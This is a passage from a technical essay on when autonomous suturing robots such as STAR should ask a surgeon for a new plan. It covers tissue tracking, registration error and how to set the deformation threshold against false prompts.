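| No-motion control, 2025 | 19.8% | 40.5% | 59.9% | 79.3% |
| Best 3D entry, 2025 | 33.0% | 51.5% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Best 3D entry, 2024 | 27.9% | 55.2% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

The distances in the 2024 results are almost certainly in millimetres, as in the methods section, although the caption gives them in pixels. The points differed between the two years, so the figures don't show whether trackers improved.

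These results are poor for a 3 mm rule. At the end of clips averaging less than eight seconds, the best tracker of 2025 placed nearly half the points more than 4 mm from their true positions. The only other three-dimensional entry scored slightly worse overall than the program that assumed no movement. The scoring was also generous because it compared each prediction with the nearest tattoo, so a tracker that drifted onto a neighbouring dot could still score well.

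A robot could make the task easier by keeping its camera still and measuring only between breaths. But the task would also be harder in one way, because a tracker would have to recognise the same tissue after many minutes and after the tool had repeatedly covered it. STAR took more than two minutes per stitch on phantoms, and its rule compares every snapshot with the first.

Tracking was much more accurate in the two-dimensional image. The best method in 2025, a general-purpose tracker called MFT, placed 95.3% of points within 16 pixels of their true positions. For the illustrative camera above, 16 pixels is about 1.3 mm sideways. Much of the three-dimensional error therefore probably comes from depth, and a robot could reduce it by combining a video tracker with structured light.

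MFT's results also show why it helps to look back to the first image. MFT uses a network called RAFT to estimate movement between the current frame and several earlier ones, including the first, and keeps the most certain result. When RAFT is run only from each frame to the next, small mistakes accumulate. In 2025, RAFT alone put 9.4% of points within 4 pixels, compared with 48.3% for MFT and 18.0% for the program that assumed no movement. No entry beat MFT in either year, although some had adapted it to surgical video. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that teams tuned their methods too closely to the data already released.

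Newer papers try to overcome the shortage of labelled surgical video. *STEP* trains a tracker first on paths that other software has estimated and then on real start and end positions from tattoos. *S3-Tracker* learns without labels, by following points forward and backward in time and penalising any that don't return to where they started. It reports results comparable to those of methods trained partly on labels. A 2025 contest entry that used the same technique scored 71.2 overall in the flat image, well below MFT's 83.5.

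Speed is less of a problem. The team that won the three-dimensional contest also had the fastest qualifying tracker in the flat-image contest, at about 26 milliseconds per frame. That is easily fast enough for a check after each stitch, and might be fast enough to stop a needle when tissue slips.

How a tracker handles a lost point is at least as important. One 2025 entry left a hidden point at its last known position until it could find it again. Displacement calculated from that output would show no movement while the point was hidden, even if the tissue had moved. The winning three-dimensional entry rejected measurements that strayed too far from the expected motion, which removes errors but might also discard a real, sudden slip. A robot's software needs to distinguish an unknown position from no movement, and either wait or notify the surgeon when the position is unknown.

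### Ultrasound, optical coherence tomography and force

Cameras measure only the surface they can see, but an ultrasound probe can show a tumour or vessel centimetres down. It sends pulses of sound into the body and calculates depth from the time the echoes take to return. Surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas for laparoscopy, and gas reflects nearly all of the sound, so the probe has to touch the organ. Pressing on the organ can itself cause the deformation the team wants to measure. Some liver tumours also have too little contrast to show up on ultrasound at all (Cordón-Avila and Abayazid, 2026, *Autonomous Robotic Respiratory Motion Compensation and Needle Insertion via MRI Correspondence Models*).

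Optical coherence tomography, by contrast, resolves details of around a hundredth of a millimetre but reaches only a millimetre or two into tissue and covers a small area. That suits the edge of a small artery. On a loop of bowel, it would measure the edge under the needle very finely but would not detect that the rest of the loop had moved.

A force sensor can detect tension that has not yet produced visible movement. STAR's sensor is mounted outside the body, where the tool joins the robot arm, so its readings combine forces from several sources. The tool's weight can be calculated and subtracted, but the port in the abdominal wall adds two unknown forces and two unknown torques, and the tissue adds three unknown forces at the tip. The sensor gives only six readings for these seven unknowns, which is too few to separate the pull on the tissue from the push of the port without further information.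 Saeidi and colleagues therefore plan to put a sensor near the tip.

A robot can also infer force from the tissue's shape. Liu, Wei and colleagues did this for a robot that pulls a flap of tissue aside (*Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, 2026). They simulated the flap as a grid of small masses joined by springs and trained a network to predict, for a given pull, the shape of the edge and the greatest force at the grip. The controller discourages movements whose predicted force exceeds a safe limit. But the simulation gives only relative forces, and real tissue may be stiffer or more fragile than the springs.

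Attachments underneath the tissue are hidden from cameras but affect how it will move. In *Bayesian Retraction Optimization for Tissue Attachment Mapping in Surgical Dissection* (Ho, Thach and colleagues, 2026), a robot lifts the tissue, scans its new shape and updates the probability that each hidden point is attached below. It then chooses the next lift to reveal as much as possible. In simulation, a point became a candidate for cutting only if at least half of its 15 nearest neighbours had an attachment probability above 0.9. On real tissue, where the software's predictions were noisier, the researchers lowered the limit to 0.83 and the required share to 41%, so the robot cut on weaker evidence. A probability for each point would still be useful in a replanning trigger, because the robot could consult the surgeon when it was unsure as well as when it had measured a large movement.

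### Rigid registration

Rigid registration can shift and rotate the plan but not change its shape, and the simplest version only shifts it. Cordón-Avila and Abayazid used this simplest version in a needle robot and tested it on an artificial liver mounted on a cart. A camera tracked a marker on the outside, and a formula fitted to earlier magnetic resonance scans estimated the tumour's movement from the marker's. The robot moved its target by that amount and inserted the needle during a simulated breath-hold.

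Over 15 insertions, the needle ended an average of 3.3 mm from the tumour's centre. The estimates of the tumour's movement were within 1 mm in each direction, and a rival method that measured the movement with an electromagnetic sensor had a similar final error. Most of the 3.3 mm therefore probably came from other steps, such as lining up the robot by hand at the start. The researchers assumed that breathing would shift the tumour without turning or deforming anything. Their cart moved in two straight lines, so the phantom was an easier test of that assumption than a living liver would be.

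With several markers, software can find the rotation as well. Let *p*ᵢ be the position of marker *i* when the surgeon approved the plan and *q*ᵢ its position now. A standard algorithm finds the best fit directly:

1. Average the old positions to get their centre *p̄*, and average the new ones to get *q̄*.
2. Subtract each centre from its own set of positions. This removes the shift and leaves the rotation.
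3. Multiply each centred old position by its new counterpart and add up the results to form a 3 × 3 matrix, *H* = Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)ᵀ.
4. Factorise the matrix as *H* = *USV*ᵀ, which separates its turning parts, *U* and *V*, from its stretching part, *S*. The rotation is *R* = *VU*ᵀ. If this comes out as a mirror image, reverse the sign of the last column of *V* and multiply again.
5. Calculate the shift, *t* = *q̄* − *Rp̄*.

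A stitch planned at *s* now belongs at *Rs* + *t*. The rotation *R* and shift *t* minimize the sum of squared distances between the transformed old markers and the new ones.

The method needs at least three markers that don't lie in a line, but STAR uses only two for the front wall. The bowel could roll about the line between them without either marker moving, so no algorithm could recover the roll from their positions.

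### Target registration error

A surgeon cares less about the markers than about the place where the needle will go. Target registration error is the distance between where registration puts a target and where the target really is. In 1998, J. Michael Fitzpatrick and colleagues derived a widely used approximation for it:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / *N*) × [1 + ⅓(*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

Here TRE is the typical target registration error and FLE is the typical error in locating one marker, both given as root-mean-square distances. *N* is the number of markers. The three axes run through the centre of the marker arrangement. The target's distances from these axes are *d*₁ to *d*₃, and the markers' root-mean-square distances from them are *f*₁ to *f*₃.

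The 1 in the brackets stands for the error in the shift, which affects every target equally. The remaining terms stand for the error in the rotation, which has little effect near the markers but more further away.

Take four markers at the corners of a regular tetrahedron with edges of 40 mm. Their spread about each axis is then 20 mm. Suppose that the camera locates each marker with an error of 1 mm. At the centre, all three values of *d* are zero, and the target registration error is √(1/4), or 0.5 mm. Now put the target 60 mm from the centre along one of the axes. Its distance from that axis is zero and its distance from each of the other two is 60 mm, so

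TRE² ≈ ¼ × [1 + ⅓(0 + 9 + 9)] = 1.75

and the error is about 1.3 mm. Doubling the number of markers without spreading them further apart would reduce it to 0.9 mm. Keeping four markers and doubling their spread would reduce it to 0.8 mm, so the team may gain more from placing markers well than from adding more of them.

The formula assumes that the errors at the markers are random, independent and equal in all directions, and that the tissue has not changed shape. But bowel often does change shape, so the true error is likely to be larger.

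Software can easily display how well the old markers fit the new ones after registration, and a surgeon could mistake that figure for the accuracy of the plan. In the tetrahedron example, the expected mismatch at the markers is about 0.7 mm wherever the target is. The error at the target is smaller than this when the target is at the centre, but nearly twice as large when it is 60 mm from the centre.

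Removing one marker, leaving three, reduces the expected mismatch from 0.7 to 0.6 mm because there are fewer positions to reconcile. The fit looks better, but the registration is worse because the error at the centre rises from 0.5 to 0.6 mm.

A good fit can also hide an error that all the markers share. If a badly calibrated camera places every marker 1 mm too far left, the markers fit perfectly and every stitch is 1 mm off. Checking accuracy requires measuring a point that the registration did not use, preferably close to the next stitch.

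### Non-rigid registration and the vaginal cuff study

Non-rigid registration allows for bending and stretching of the tissue. For example, two markers are 30 mm apart along an edge, with stitches planned 10 and 20 mm from the first. The edge then stretches, moving the second marker to 33 mm. A rigid fit cannot stretch the plan, so it shifts it by 1.5 mm, which puts the stitches at 11.5 and 21.5 mm and leaves a 1.5 mm error at each marker. A non-rigid fit stretches the plan with the edge and puts the stitches at 11 and 22 mm, which is correct if the tissue stretched evenly.

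Before the laparoscopic trials, researchers used this approach with STAR to close artificial vaginal cuffs. The vaginal cuff is the open end of the vagina left after a surgeon removes the uterus. Each artificial cuff was a ring of synthetic tissue 5 cm across with a wall 5 mm thick. The operator clicked on the fluorescent markers in the camera image, and the software found the shortest path between them over the scanned surface. It then spaced six stitch positions evenly along each half of the edge.

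After every stitch, the software updated the remaining positions with an algorithm called thin-plate spline robust point matching. A thin-plate spline is a smooth warp modelled on the way a thin metal sheet bends when someone pushes it at a few points. The algorithm looks for the warp *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ‖*y*ᵢ − *f*(*m*ᵢ)‖² + *λT*‖*Lf*‖²

In the first part, *m*ᵢ is a marker's position before the latest stitch and *y*ᵢ is the current estimate of where that marker went. This part is small when the warp carries the old markers onto the new ones. The second part penalizes bending, which rules out wild distortions that happen to fit. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *T* weakens it as the calculation goes on.

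The software can start without knowing which old marker corresponds to which new one. While *T* is high, each *y*ᵢ can be a blend of several measured positions, and the warp stays stiff. The algorithm alternates between improving the matches and the warp, lowering *T* each time. As *T* falls, the estimates settle on the measured markers, and the warp bends more freely to reach them. When *T* reaches its final value, the software applies the warp to the stitch positions and sends the new positions to the program that plans the robot's movements. The published procedure has no step in which a person approves them.

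The researchers compared two closures by STAR with four by an expert surgeon using laparoscopic instruments. An assistant handled the loose thread for the robot. STAR's stitches were 1.27 mm closer together on average, and the spacing was 2.6 times more consistent. Its bites, the distances from the tissue's edge to the needle's entry point, were 2.98 mm larger and 2.4 times more consistent. STAR took almost five minutes longer, and the surgeon closed the cuff more completely. The researchers attributed this partly to the robot tying only the first knot and not the final one, and partly to their lack of practice in handling the thread.

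Two closures is a very small sample, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the updates. The researchers never ran STAR with a fixed plan on the same phantoms or measured how far each updated position was from the correct place on the tissue. The motorised needle may account for much of the consistency, as it may in the later trials.

The algorithm also builds each plan on the previous one, so errors can accumulate. If each update added an independent error of 0.5 mm, a stitch would be about 1.1 mm off after five updates. The later STAR avoided this by scanning the bowel again and making a completely new plan, which took more time and required a decision by the operator.

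Because the warp is fitted to the markers, its accuracy elsewhere depends on the tissue bending smoothly, but bowel may fold sharply beside a tight stitch. A warp that is allowed to bend enough can match the markers almost exactly, so a close fit is even weaker evidence of accuracy than it is for rigid registration.

### Two changes that marker displacement misjudges

STAR's 3 mm rule does not use this registration, only the distance each marker has moved. Two simple cases show the limits of this measure.

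Suppose first that the whole bowel shifts 4 mm to the right without changing shape. Every marker moves 4 mm, which triggers the rule, and the operator has to go through another round of planning. The old plan is now in the wrong place, but rigid registration would show a 4 mm shift with no rotation, and moving the plan by that amount would put every stitch at its intended place on the bowel. The surgeon's approval would add little unless the shift had brought the bowel near another organ or out of the tool's reach.

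In the second case, two markers lie 20 mm apart on a straight edge and stay still while the tissue between them bulges outwards by 5 mm. The measured displacement is zero, so this is a missed deformation, a change that spoils the plan without setting off the trigger. Half the width of STAR's jaw is less than 3 mm, so tissue 5 mm from its expected position would lie outside a jaw centred on the old plan. If the bulge is an arc of a circle, the edge is now 23 mm long instead of 20, so at 3 mm spacing the plan is also about one stitch short.

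Neither kind of registration would account for the bulge if the software used only the markers. The markers haven't moved, so both algorithms would leave the plan unchanged. Only a measurement of the tissue between the markers, such as a new surface scan, would reveal the bulge.

A surface scan can miss rotation. If a round end of bowel turns about its own axis, so that its edge slides 4 mm around the circle, the outline stays the same. Scans taken before and after the turn may match perfectly, even though every planned stitch is now in the wrong place on the tissue. µSTAR's artery turned in much the same way.

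| Change in the tissue | Marker movement | Mismatch at the markers after a rigid fit | Difference between surface scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bowel shifts 4 mm | 4 mm, rule fires | None | Up to 4 mm |
| Edge bulges 5 mm between still markers | None, rule does not fire | None | 5 mm |
| Round end turns, edge slides 4 mm | About 4 mm, rule fires | None | None |

The values in the table assume perfect measurements, without the sensor noise of real ones. They suggest that the software could check in stages whether it needs a new plan. It could first use the markers to find any shift or rotation and move the plan to match. It could then scan the surface and compare it with the old scan, moved by the same amount. It would ask the surgeon for a new plan only if the two surfaces still differed, if a shift or rotation could no longer explain the markers' positions, or if the bowel had moved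 so far that the setting of the operation had changed.

STAR has both kinds of camera that such a trigger would need, but scanning after every stitch would lengthen an operation that already takes about an hour. The camera would have to move into its measuring position and back each time, with the tool out of the way. Saeidi and colleagues plan to build a camera that can scan accurately from further away, so it would not have to move.

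## Choosing the threshold that triggers a request

A replanning trigger relies on imperfect measurements, so it will sometimes be wrong at any deformation threshold. A low threshold produces many false prompts, which take up the surgeon's time and attention, while a high threshold leads to missed deformations, which can put a needle in the wrong place.

### Two kinds of error

If an observer could tell after every stitch whether the plan was still good enough, the trigger could be checked against those judgments. Its sensitivity is the share of bad plans for which it fires, and its specificity is the share of good plans for which it does not fire. A trigger with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 5% of bad plans and raises a false prompt for 10% of good ones.

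An observer judging whether the old plan has become bad needs a standard that is separate from the trigger. If a plan counted as bad whenever a marker had moved more than 3 mm, STAR's rule would be right by definition, apart from measurement error. A better standard would be whether the next stitch, placed by the old plan, would catch both layers of bowel at an acceptable spacing and depth.

Plotting sensitivity against the false prompt rate for every possible threshold gives a trade-off curve called a receiver operating characteristic. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested two points on such a curve with a simulated cockpit display that warned student pilots of approaching aircraft. Lowering the threshold increased the share of real conflicts that set off the alert from 78% to 91%, but also increased the share of harmless aircraft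 that did so from 29% to 47%.

Changing the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires better measurement. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarms for faulty products that were equally balanced between misses and false alarms. One distinguished good products from bad ones more clearly, and 90% of its alarms were correct, compared with 70% for the other.

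Saeidi and colleagues did not report either error rate for STAR. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a robot that pulls tissue into a desired shape. The robot runs five neural networks side by side and asks a person to take over if the differences between their outputs do not shrink fast enough after the first movement. It asks for a takeover rather than a new plan, but the detection problem is the same.

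In 40 trials on raw chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times without help. A trigger based on the networks' disagreement about position caught 19 of these failures and caused needless requests for help in four of the other 19 trials. Adding a second trigger based on rotation caught 20 failures but raised the needless requests to nine.

Thompson and colleagues set the thresholds using 30 earlier trials on chicken. The position threshold worked on beef without adjustment. In a new task with two robotic arms, however, it triggered requests for help in seven of ten trials, although only one trial needed it. A threshold that works for closing bowel may need to be set again for another organ or another step of the same operation.

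### False prompts from measurement noise

A marker's measured position varies slightly between snapshots, even if the tissue stays still. The example below uses STAR's rule but assumes the size of these errors. Three markers sit on still tissue while the robot places 24 stitches, and the trigger fires if any marker appears more than 3 mm from its position in the first snapshot.

Let *σ* be the typical error along each axis in one snapshot and *L* the threshold. Both snapshots contribute an error, so the difference between them has a typical error of *σ*√2 per axis. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one marker crosses the threshold at one check is

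*P* = erfc(*a*) + (2*a*/√π) e^(−*a*²), where *a* = *L*/(2*σ*)

and erfc is a standard function for the tails of a bell curve. With errors of 0.5 mm per axis, *a* is 3 and *P* is 0.00044. Three markers and 24 checks give 72 comparisons, so the chance of any false prompt in the operation is about 3%.

With errors of 0.8 mm, *P* rises to 7.1%. At least one of the three markers then crosses the threshold at about a fifth of the checks, causing about five false prompts per operation. A 60% increase in measurement error thus raises the expected number of false prompts about 150-fold.

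These prompts would cluster in some operations, because every comparison uses the same first snapshot and an error in it affects all 24 checks. With errors of 0.8 mm, a marker recorded 2 mm out of place in the first snapshot would cross the threshold about four times in one operation, compared with once in about 15 operations for a marker recorded perfectly. Making a new plan includes taking a new first snapshot, which usually ends a run of repeated prompts, so a surgeon who accepted every prompt would see somewhat fewer than five.

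The camera could reduce the noise by taking several snapshots during each pause in breathing, which lasts just over a second. If the errors were independent, averaging four snapshots would halve them from 0.8 mm to 0.4 mm, and a false prompt would occur in about one operation in 4,000. But averaging cannot remove an error that lasts for the whole pause. For example, the bowel may come to rest at a slightly different height after each breath.

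Noise can also hide a real movement. In the next table, the errors are still 0.5 mm, but one marker really moves 3.5 mm.

| Deformation threshold | Chance of catching the 3.5 mm movement at one check | False prompts per operation on still tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 99% | 3.2 |
| 2.5 mm | 95% | 0.4 |
| 3 mm | 82% | 0.03 |
| 3.5 mm | 58% | 0.001 |

The table shows the trade-off between missed movements and false prompts. It also shows why designers should set the threshold below the distance where harm begins. If a 3.5 mm movement is harmful, a 3.5 mm threshold misses it about four times in ten. Halving the errors to 0.25 mm would let the 3 mm threshold catch 94% of the movements with almost no false prompts.

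### Weighing the two errors

To choose among these thresholds, designers have to decide how much worse a missed deformation is than a false prompt. Let *P* now be the share of checks at which the plan really is bad. The expected cost of one check is

*C*(miss) × *P* × (1 − sensitivity) + *C*(false) × (1 − *P*) × (1 − specificity)

where *C*(miss) and *C*(false) are the costs of the two errors. The cheapest threshold is the point on the trade-off curve where the slope equals

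[*C*(false) / *C*(miss)] × [(1 − *P*) / *P*]

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives an equivalent formula for medical tests. The slope of the ROC curve is how much sensitivity rises for each small increase in the false prompt rate. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the missed deformations it prevents outweigh the false prompts it adds.

If the software can estimate the probability that the plan is bad, the rule becomes simpler. It should prompt the surgeon when that probability exceeds

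*C*(false) / [*C*(false) + *C*(miss)]

*Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains this rule with a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy. If he would have one only when his risk of cancer is at least 20%, he treats a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

Under this rule, the best of the four thresholds in the table depends on how bad a missed movement is judged to be relative to a false prompt, and on how often the movement occurs. If the 3.5 mm movement occurs at 1% of checks and missing it is as bad as ten false prompts, 3 mm is best. At the same frequency, 2.5 mm is best if a miss is as bad as 20 or 100 false prompts, and 2 mm is best if it is as bad as 1,000. If the movement occurs at 5% of checks, 2.5 mm is already better than 3 mm when a miss is as bad as ten false prompts.

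Designers cannot avoid weighing misses against false alarms by choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, a method known as the Youden index. Smits shows that this method treats a miss as (1 − *P*)/*P* times worse than a false alarm, where *P* is the proportion of checks at which real deformation occurs. A miss therefore counts as 99 times worse if *P* is 1% but only 19 times worse if *P* is 5%, even though a misplaced stitch does the same harm to the patient in both cases.

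Needless requests can also be dangerous. Thompson and colleagues account for the chance that one distracts the person from another patient or robot and causes a failure there, but they give no value for this chance and instead set their thresholds by aiming for particular error rates. If that chance were 2%, one missed failure would be as harmful as 50 needless requests, and the robot should ask for help whenever its own chance of failing exceeded about 2%.

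### When real deformation is rare

A trigger with high sensitivity and specificity can still often be wrong when it fires. For example, if 5% of 1,000 stitches involve real deformation, a trigger with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 47.5 of those 50 on average. It also fires falsely for 5% of the other 950, which is another 47.5, so half of all prompts are false.

If only 1% of stitches involve real deformation, the trigger fires correctly 9.5 times and falsely 49.5 times per 1,000 stitches, so about 84% of prompts are false. In operations with 24 stitches, the surgeon would see about one false prompt per operation and one correct prompt every four operations. To reduce the false share to half, the designers would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99%.

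*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings from even a good detector will be false. According to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

Experiments can understate the share of needless requests because researchers usually include plenty of the events they want to detect. The robot tested by Thompson and colleagues would have failed in 52.5% of trials without help, and only four of the position trigger's 23 requests were needless. If the robot failed in 5% of trials and the error rates stayed the same, about 82% of its requests would be needless. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers should accept extra false alerts because misses were more harmful, but more than half of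 the aircraft in their test posed real conflicts.

Running several triggers at once increases the number of prompts. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* reports a simulation with nine alarms, one per symptom. Each went off before 10% of treatments, and at least one went off before 35.7%. Independent alarms would have reached about 61%, so the symptoms must have tended to worsen together. The researchers then tried to reduce the 35.7% to 10% by applying one risk threshold to all nine symptoms, but the system no longer raised any alarms for anxiety or nausea, which worsened least often.

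A surgical robot might have separate triggers for marker movement, tool collision and thread tension. If its designers applied one probability threshold to all of them, the robot might never warn of a rare but serious event. Basing each trigger's threshold on the harm it is meant to prevent would avoid this.

The likelihood that tissue has moved also varies within an operation. It is much higher just after an assistant has adjusted a stay suture than after an ordinary stitch. If the threshold is set by weighing missed deformations against unnecessary requests, it should therefore be lower for the first check after such an event.

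### Slow drift

STAR compares the tissue with the first snapshot, so it detects slow drift that it would miss if it renewed the reference image after every stitch, but it detects the drift late. If the tissue moves 1 mm in the same direction with every stitch, the displacement after the third stitch is exactly 3 mm, which is not above the threshold. The robot therefore places the fourth stitch with the tissue already 3 mm out of position and requests a new plan only afterwards, when the displacement is 4 mm.

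Software could instead predict the tissue's position at the next stitch by assuming that the tissue will move as far as it did last time. The software would then request a new plan after the third stitch, because the predicted displacement is 4 mm.

Prediction makes noise worse, however, because it combines the errors of three snapshots and counts the latest one twice. With errors of 0.5 mm, the software would wrongly predict that a marker on still tissue will move past 3 mm at about 11% of checks, compared with false triggers at 0.04% of checks under STAR's rule. Fitting a trend to many stitches would reduce the noise, but the software would take longer to detect drift.

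Approving a new plan also replaces the reference image used to measure movement. In the drift example, the surgeon could approve six new plans, each after a 4 mm movement, and never see that the bowel had moved 24 mm in total. The software could show the total if it also kept a reference image from the start of the operation. Comparisons with that image would need a looser threshold because the bowel swells over time and markers can detach.

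### Distance to a vessel

STAR's 3 mm threshold comes from the size of the tool's jaw, so it is the same whether the nearest artery is 2 mm or 20 mm from the needle. If the artery is 2 mm away, the tissue could move 2.5 mm and bring the artery into the needle's path without the robot asking for a new plan.

The threshold could be lower when the planned needle path passes close to a vessel. If *d* is the distance from the path to the nearest vessel and *m* is a safety margin, the software would use 3 mm or *d* − *m*, whichever is smaller. With a margin of 1.5 mm, a vessel 4 mm away would lower the threshold to 2.5 mm. A more refined version would also consider direction, since tissue movement that carries the vessel away from the needle doesn't make hitting it more likely.

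This approach fails when the vessel is very close. At a distance of 2 mm, the threshold would be 0.5 mm. With errors of 0.5 mm per axis, a marker on still tissue would appear to cross that threshold at 92% of checks, so the robot would prompt the surgeon after almost every stitch, whether or not the tissue had moved. The team would need a better sensor, a needle path further from the vessel, or a surgeon to place that stitch by hand.

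The software would also need the locations of the vessels. *SurgAM* (2026) criticises robots that follow markers or register anatomy to a preoperative plan because they typically cannot identify the kind of tissue they are working on, which leaves them vulnerable to unexpected deformation. STAR's markers give the software the corners of the bowel but no information about an artery behind it.

### Thresholds that change with uncertainty

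A fixed threshold does not account for differences in measurement quality. Blood or an instrument may hide part of the tissue, and *Deformable State Estimation for Autonomous Surgical Tissue Retraction Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the robot's information when it makes a decision as noisy and limited to a few points on the surface.

The robot could raise its threshold when measurements become noisier, as some radars do to keep their rate of false alarms constant. If the errors in the earlier illustration grew from 0.5 to 0.8 mm, a threshold of 4.8 mm would keep the chance of a false prompt at about 3% per operation. But the chance of catching a 3.5 mm movement would fall from 82% to about 19%, so the surgeon would get fewer warnings of real movement when the robot's view of the tissue was poor.

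The software can instead prompt the surgeon unless the tissue has very probably stayed within 3 mm. If a miss is as bad as 20 false prompts, the software should prompt when the probability that the tissue has moved more than 3 mm exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If measured displacements have a typical error of 0.7 mm and the software treats all true displacements as equally likely before measurement, it would prompt at any measured displacement above about 1.8 mm. A larger error would lower this threshold.

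That rule is too cautious because it doesn't account for how rarely tissue moves. On still tissue with three markers, it would trigger a request at nearly a quarter of checks. If large movements are rare, a 2 mm reading is more likely to come from sensor noise than from a real movement of over 3 mm. Designers would therefore have to measure both how often the tissue moves and how noisy the sensor is to choose a sensible threshold.

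The quickest response to an uncertain measurement is often to take another one. Waiting for the next breath takes about four seconds, whereas each plan in STAR's pig trial took nearly three minutes. The software could keep the normal threshold and measure again whenever the result was close to it or a marker was hidden. It would notify the surgeon only if the uncertainty remained after several breaths.

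### Checking between stitches or continuously

STAR checks only between stitches, so it can miss a slip that happens as the needle approaches. A camera that checked 30 times a second for 55 minutes would make about 99,000 checks. With errors of 0.5 mm and three markers, tissue that had not moved would appear to cross the 3 mm threshold about 130 times. Neighbouring frames share much of their error, so many of these crossings would merge into single events, but there could still be far too many prompts.

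Breathing is an even bigger source of false prompts. The moving platform in STAR's phantom trial imitated breathing with an amplitude of 3 mm, as large as the threshold. A continuous check would have to compare the tissue's position with the one expected at that moment in the breath. It would also need a view that the suturing tool did not block.

For a continuous monitor, the false alarm rate per hour is more informative than specificity because it shows how often staff will be interrupted. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* reports this rate for software that uses wearable sensors to detect people getting out of bed. Moving from a low threshold to a high one cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, but it also cut the share of relevant movements detected from 94.1% to 87.0%. At similar rates, a suturing robot would raise about four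 false alarms during an hour-long join with the low threshold, or fewer than one with the high threshold.

If tissue slipped while the needle was approaching, the robot could use the continuous check to stop its motors briefly without asking the surgeon anything. It could resume if the tissue returned to its expected position, and use the slower, more accurate check between stitches to decide whether to request a new plan. The continuous check could ignore brief errors by requiring the tissue to be out of position for five frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, that would take a sixth of a second, a third of the time the needle needs to pass through the bowel.

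### Replanning without asking

A trigger with one threshold leaves the plan unchanged until the tissue has moved past that threshold. If the bowel moves 2.9 mm, STAR reports to the operator that the old plan is still usable, and the next stitch could be 2.9 mm off. Software that moved the plan along with the tissue could correct most of this error without interrupting anyone. An earlier version of STAR updated its stitch positions this way after each stitch in the artificial vaginal cuffs.

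Asking the surgeon about small changes adds little. If the whole bowel has moved 1 mm to the right, the surgeon can't judge by eye whether each stitch should move by 1 mm or 1.2 mm. If the robot handled these cases automatically, the surgeon would get fewer prompts, and a larger share of them would concern real problems.

The software would still need to leave the plan unchanged when the measured movement is below some limit. With errors of 0.5 mm per axis, a marker on still tissue appears to move 1.1 mm on average. A robot that adjusted its plan after every such reading would mostly be responding to measurement error.

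The main objection to automatic replanning is that many small changes can add up to a plan that nobody approved. Suppose the software can change the spacing between stitches by up to 0.2 mm at a time without approval. Ten increases of 0.2 mm would widen a 3 mm spacing to 5 mm without triggering a request. Saeidi and colleagues chose 3 mm because earlier work had related spacing to tissue thickness and stitch depth in joins that did not leak. That evidence would not support a spacing of 5 mm.

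The obvious remedy is to compare each new plan with the last one the surgeon approved, rather than the previous plan. The software could then make small changes without asking until their total reached a limit. But designers have to decide what counts as a change. If the bowel moves 10 mm and every stitch moves with it, the stitches have all changed position in the abdomen but are still in the same places on the bowel. A surgeon who approved "a stitch every 3 mm along this edge" would probably consider it the same plan.

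The limit should therefore apply mainly to changes relative to the tissue, such as the spacing, depth and number of stitches. The software could check separately whether a shift of the whole plan has moved the needle too close to another organ or the tool near the end of its reach.

A limit on how far the stitches shift on the tissue works only if the software tracks the tissue correctly. If it mistakes one part of the bowel's edge for another, it will record no change even though the stitches have shifted, and the limit will never be reached. The same registration error would affect both the plan and the check on it, so the robot would need another source of information. It could make a fresh scan every few stitches, or show the surgeon the approved stitch positions over a current picture of the bowel, even when no trigger had fired.

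## Motion checks in robots already used on patients

No robot is known to have sewn a patient's bowel by itself, so there are no patient data on how often a suturing robot would ask for a new plan. But robots that mill bone, aim radiation, insert needles or carry a catheter into the lung are already used on patients, and movement can make their plans wrong too. The bone and radiation robots detect movement and stop by themselves. The physician using a needle robot takes a scan partway through and corrects the path. The lung robot usually can't detect that its target has moved, so the physician has to check.

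### Bone robots with a motion monitor

Surgeons first used ROBODOC on patients in 1992. It mills a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip, following a plan the surgeon made from a CT scan. The TSolution One is its successor.

Dungy and Netravali (2016), in *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, describe how a robot mills the thigh bone for a hip replacement. The surgeon puts a 5 mm pin in the head of the thigh bone, fixes the pin rigidly to the robot's base, and touches points on the bone with a probe so that the software can match it to the scan. Milling takes 5 to 15 minutes, while a bone motion monitor on the thigh bone checks whether the bone has moved from its original position. If it has, the robot stops cutting immediately. The surgeon then touches small reference points on the bone, called recovery markers, so that the software can work out the bone's new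 position, and milling resumes.

The robot cannot continue until the surgeon has done this, but the surgeon does not have to judge a new plan, because the cavity keeps its shape and its place in the bone. The FDA's clearance depends on that rigidity. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) limits ROBODOC to operations "where references to rigid anatomical structures may be made".

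Recovery methods have varied. Mittelstadt (2002), in *Method for determining the location and orientation of a bone*, a patent for the robot's maker, describes relocating at least three fixed points after the bone may have moved. The knee version of the TSolution One uses two markers, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019). The hip version adds a region further down the thigh bone because the software must track the bone around the tip of the implant.

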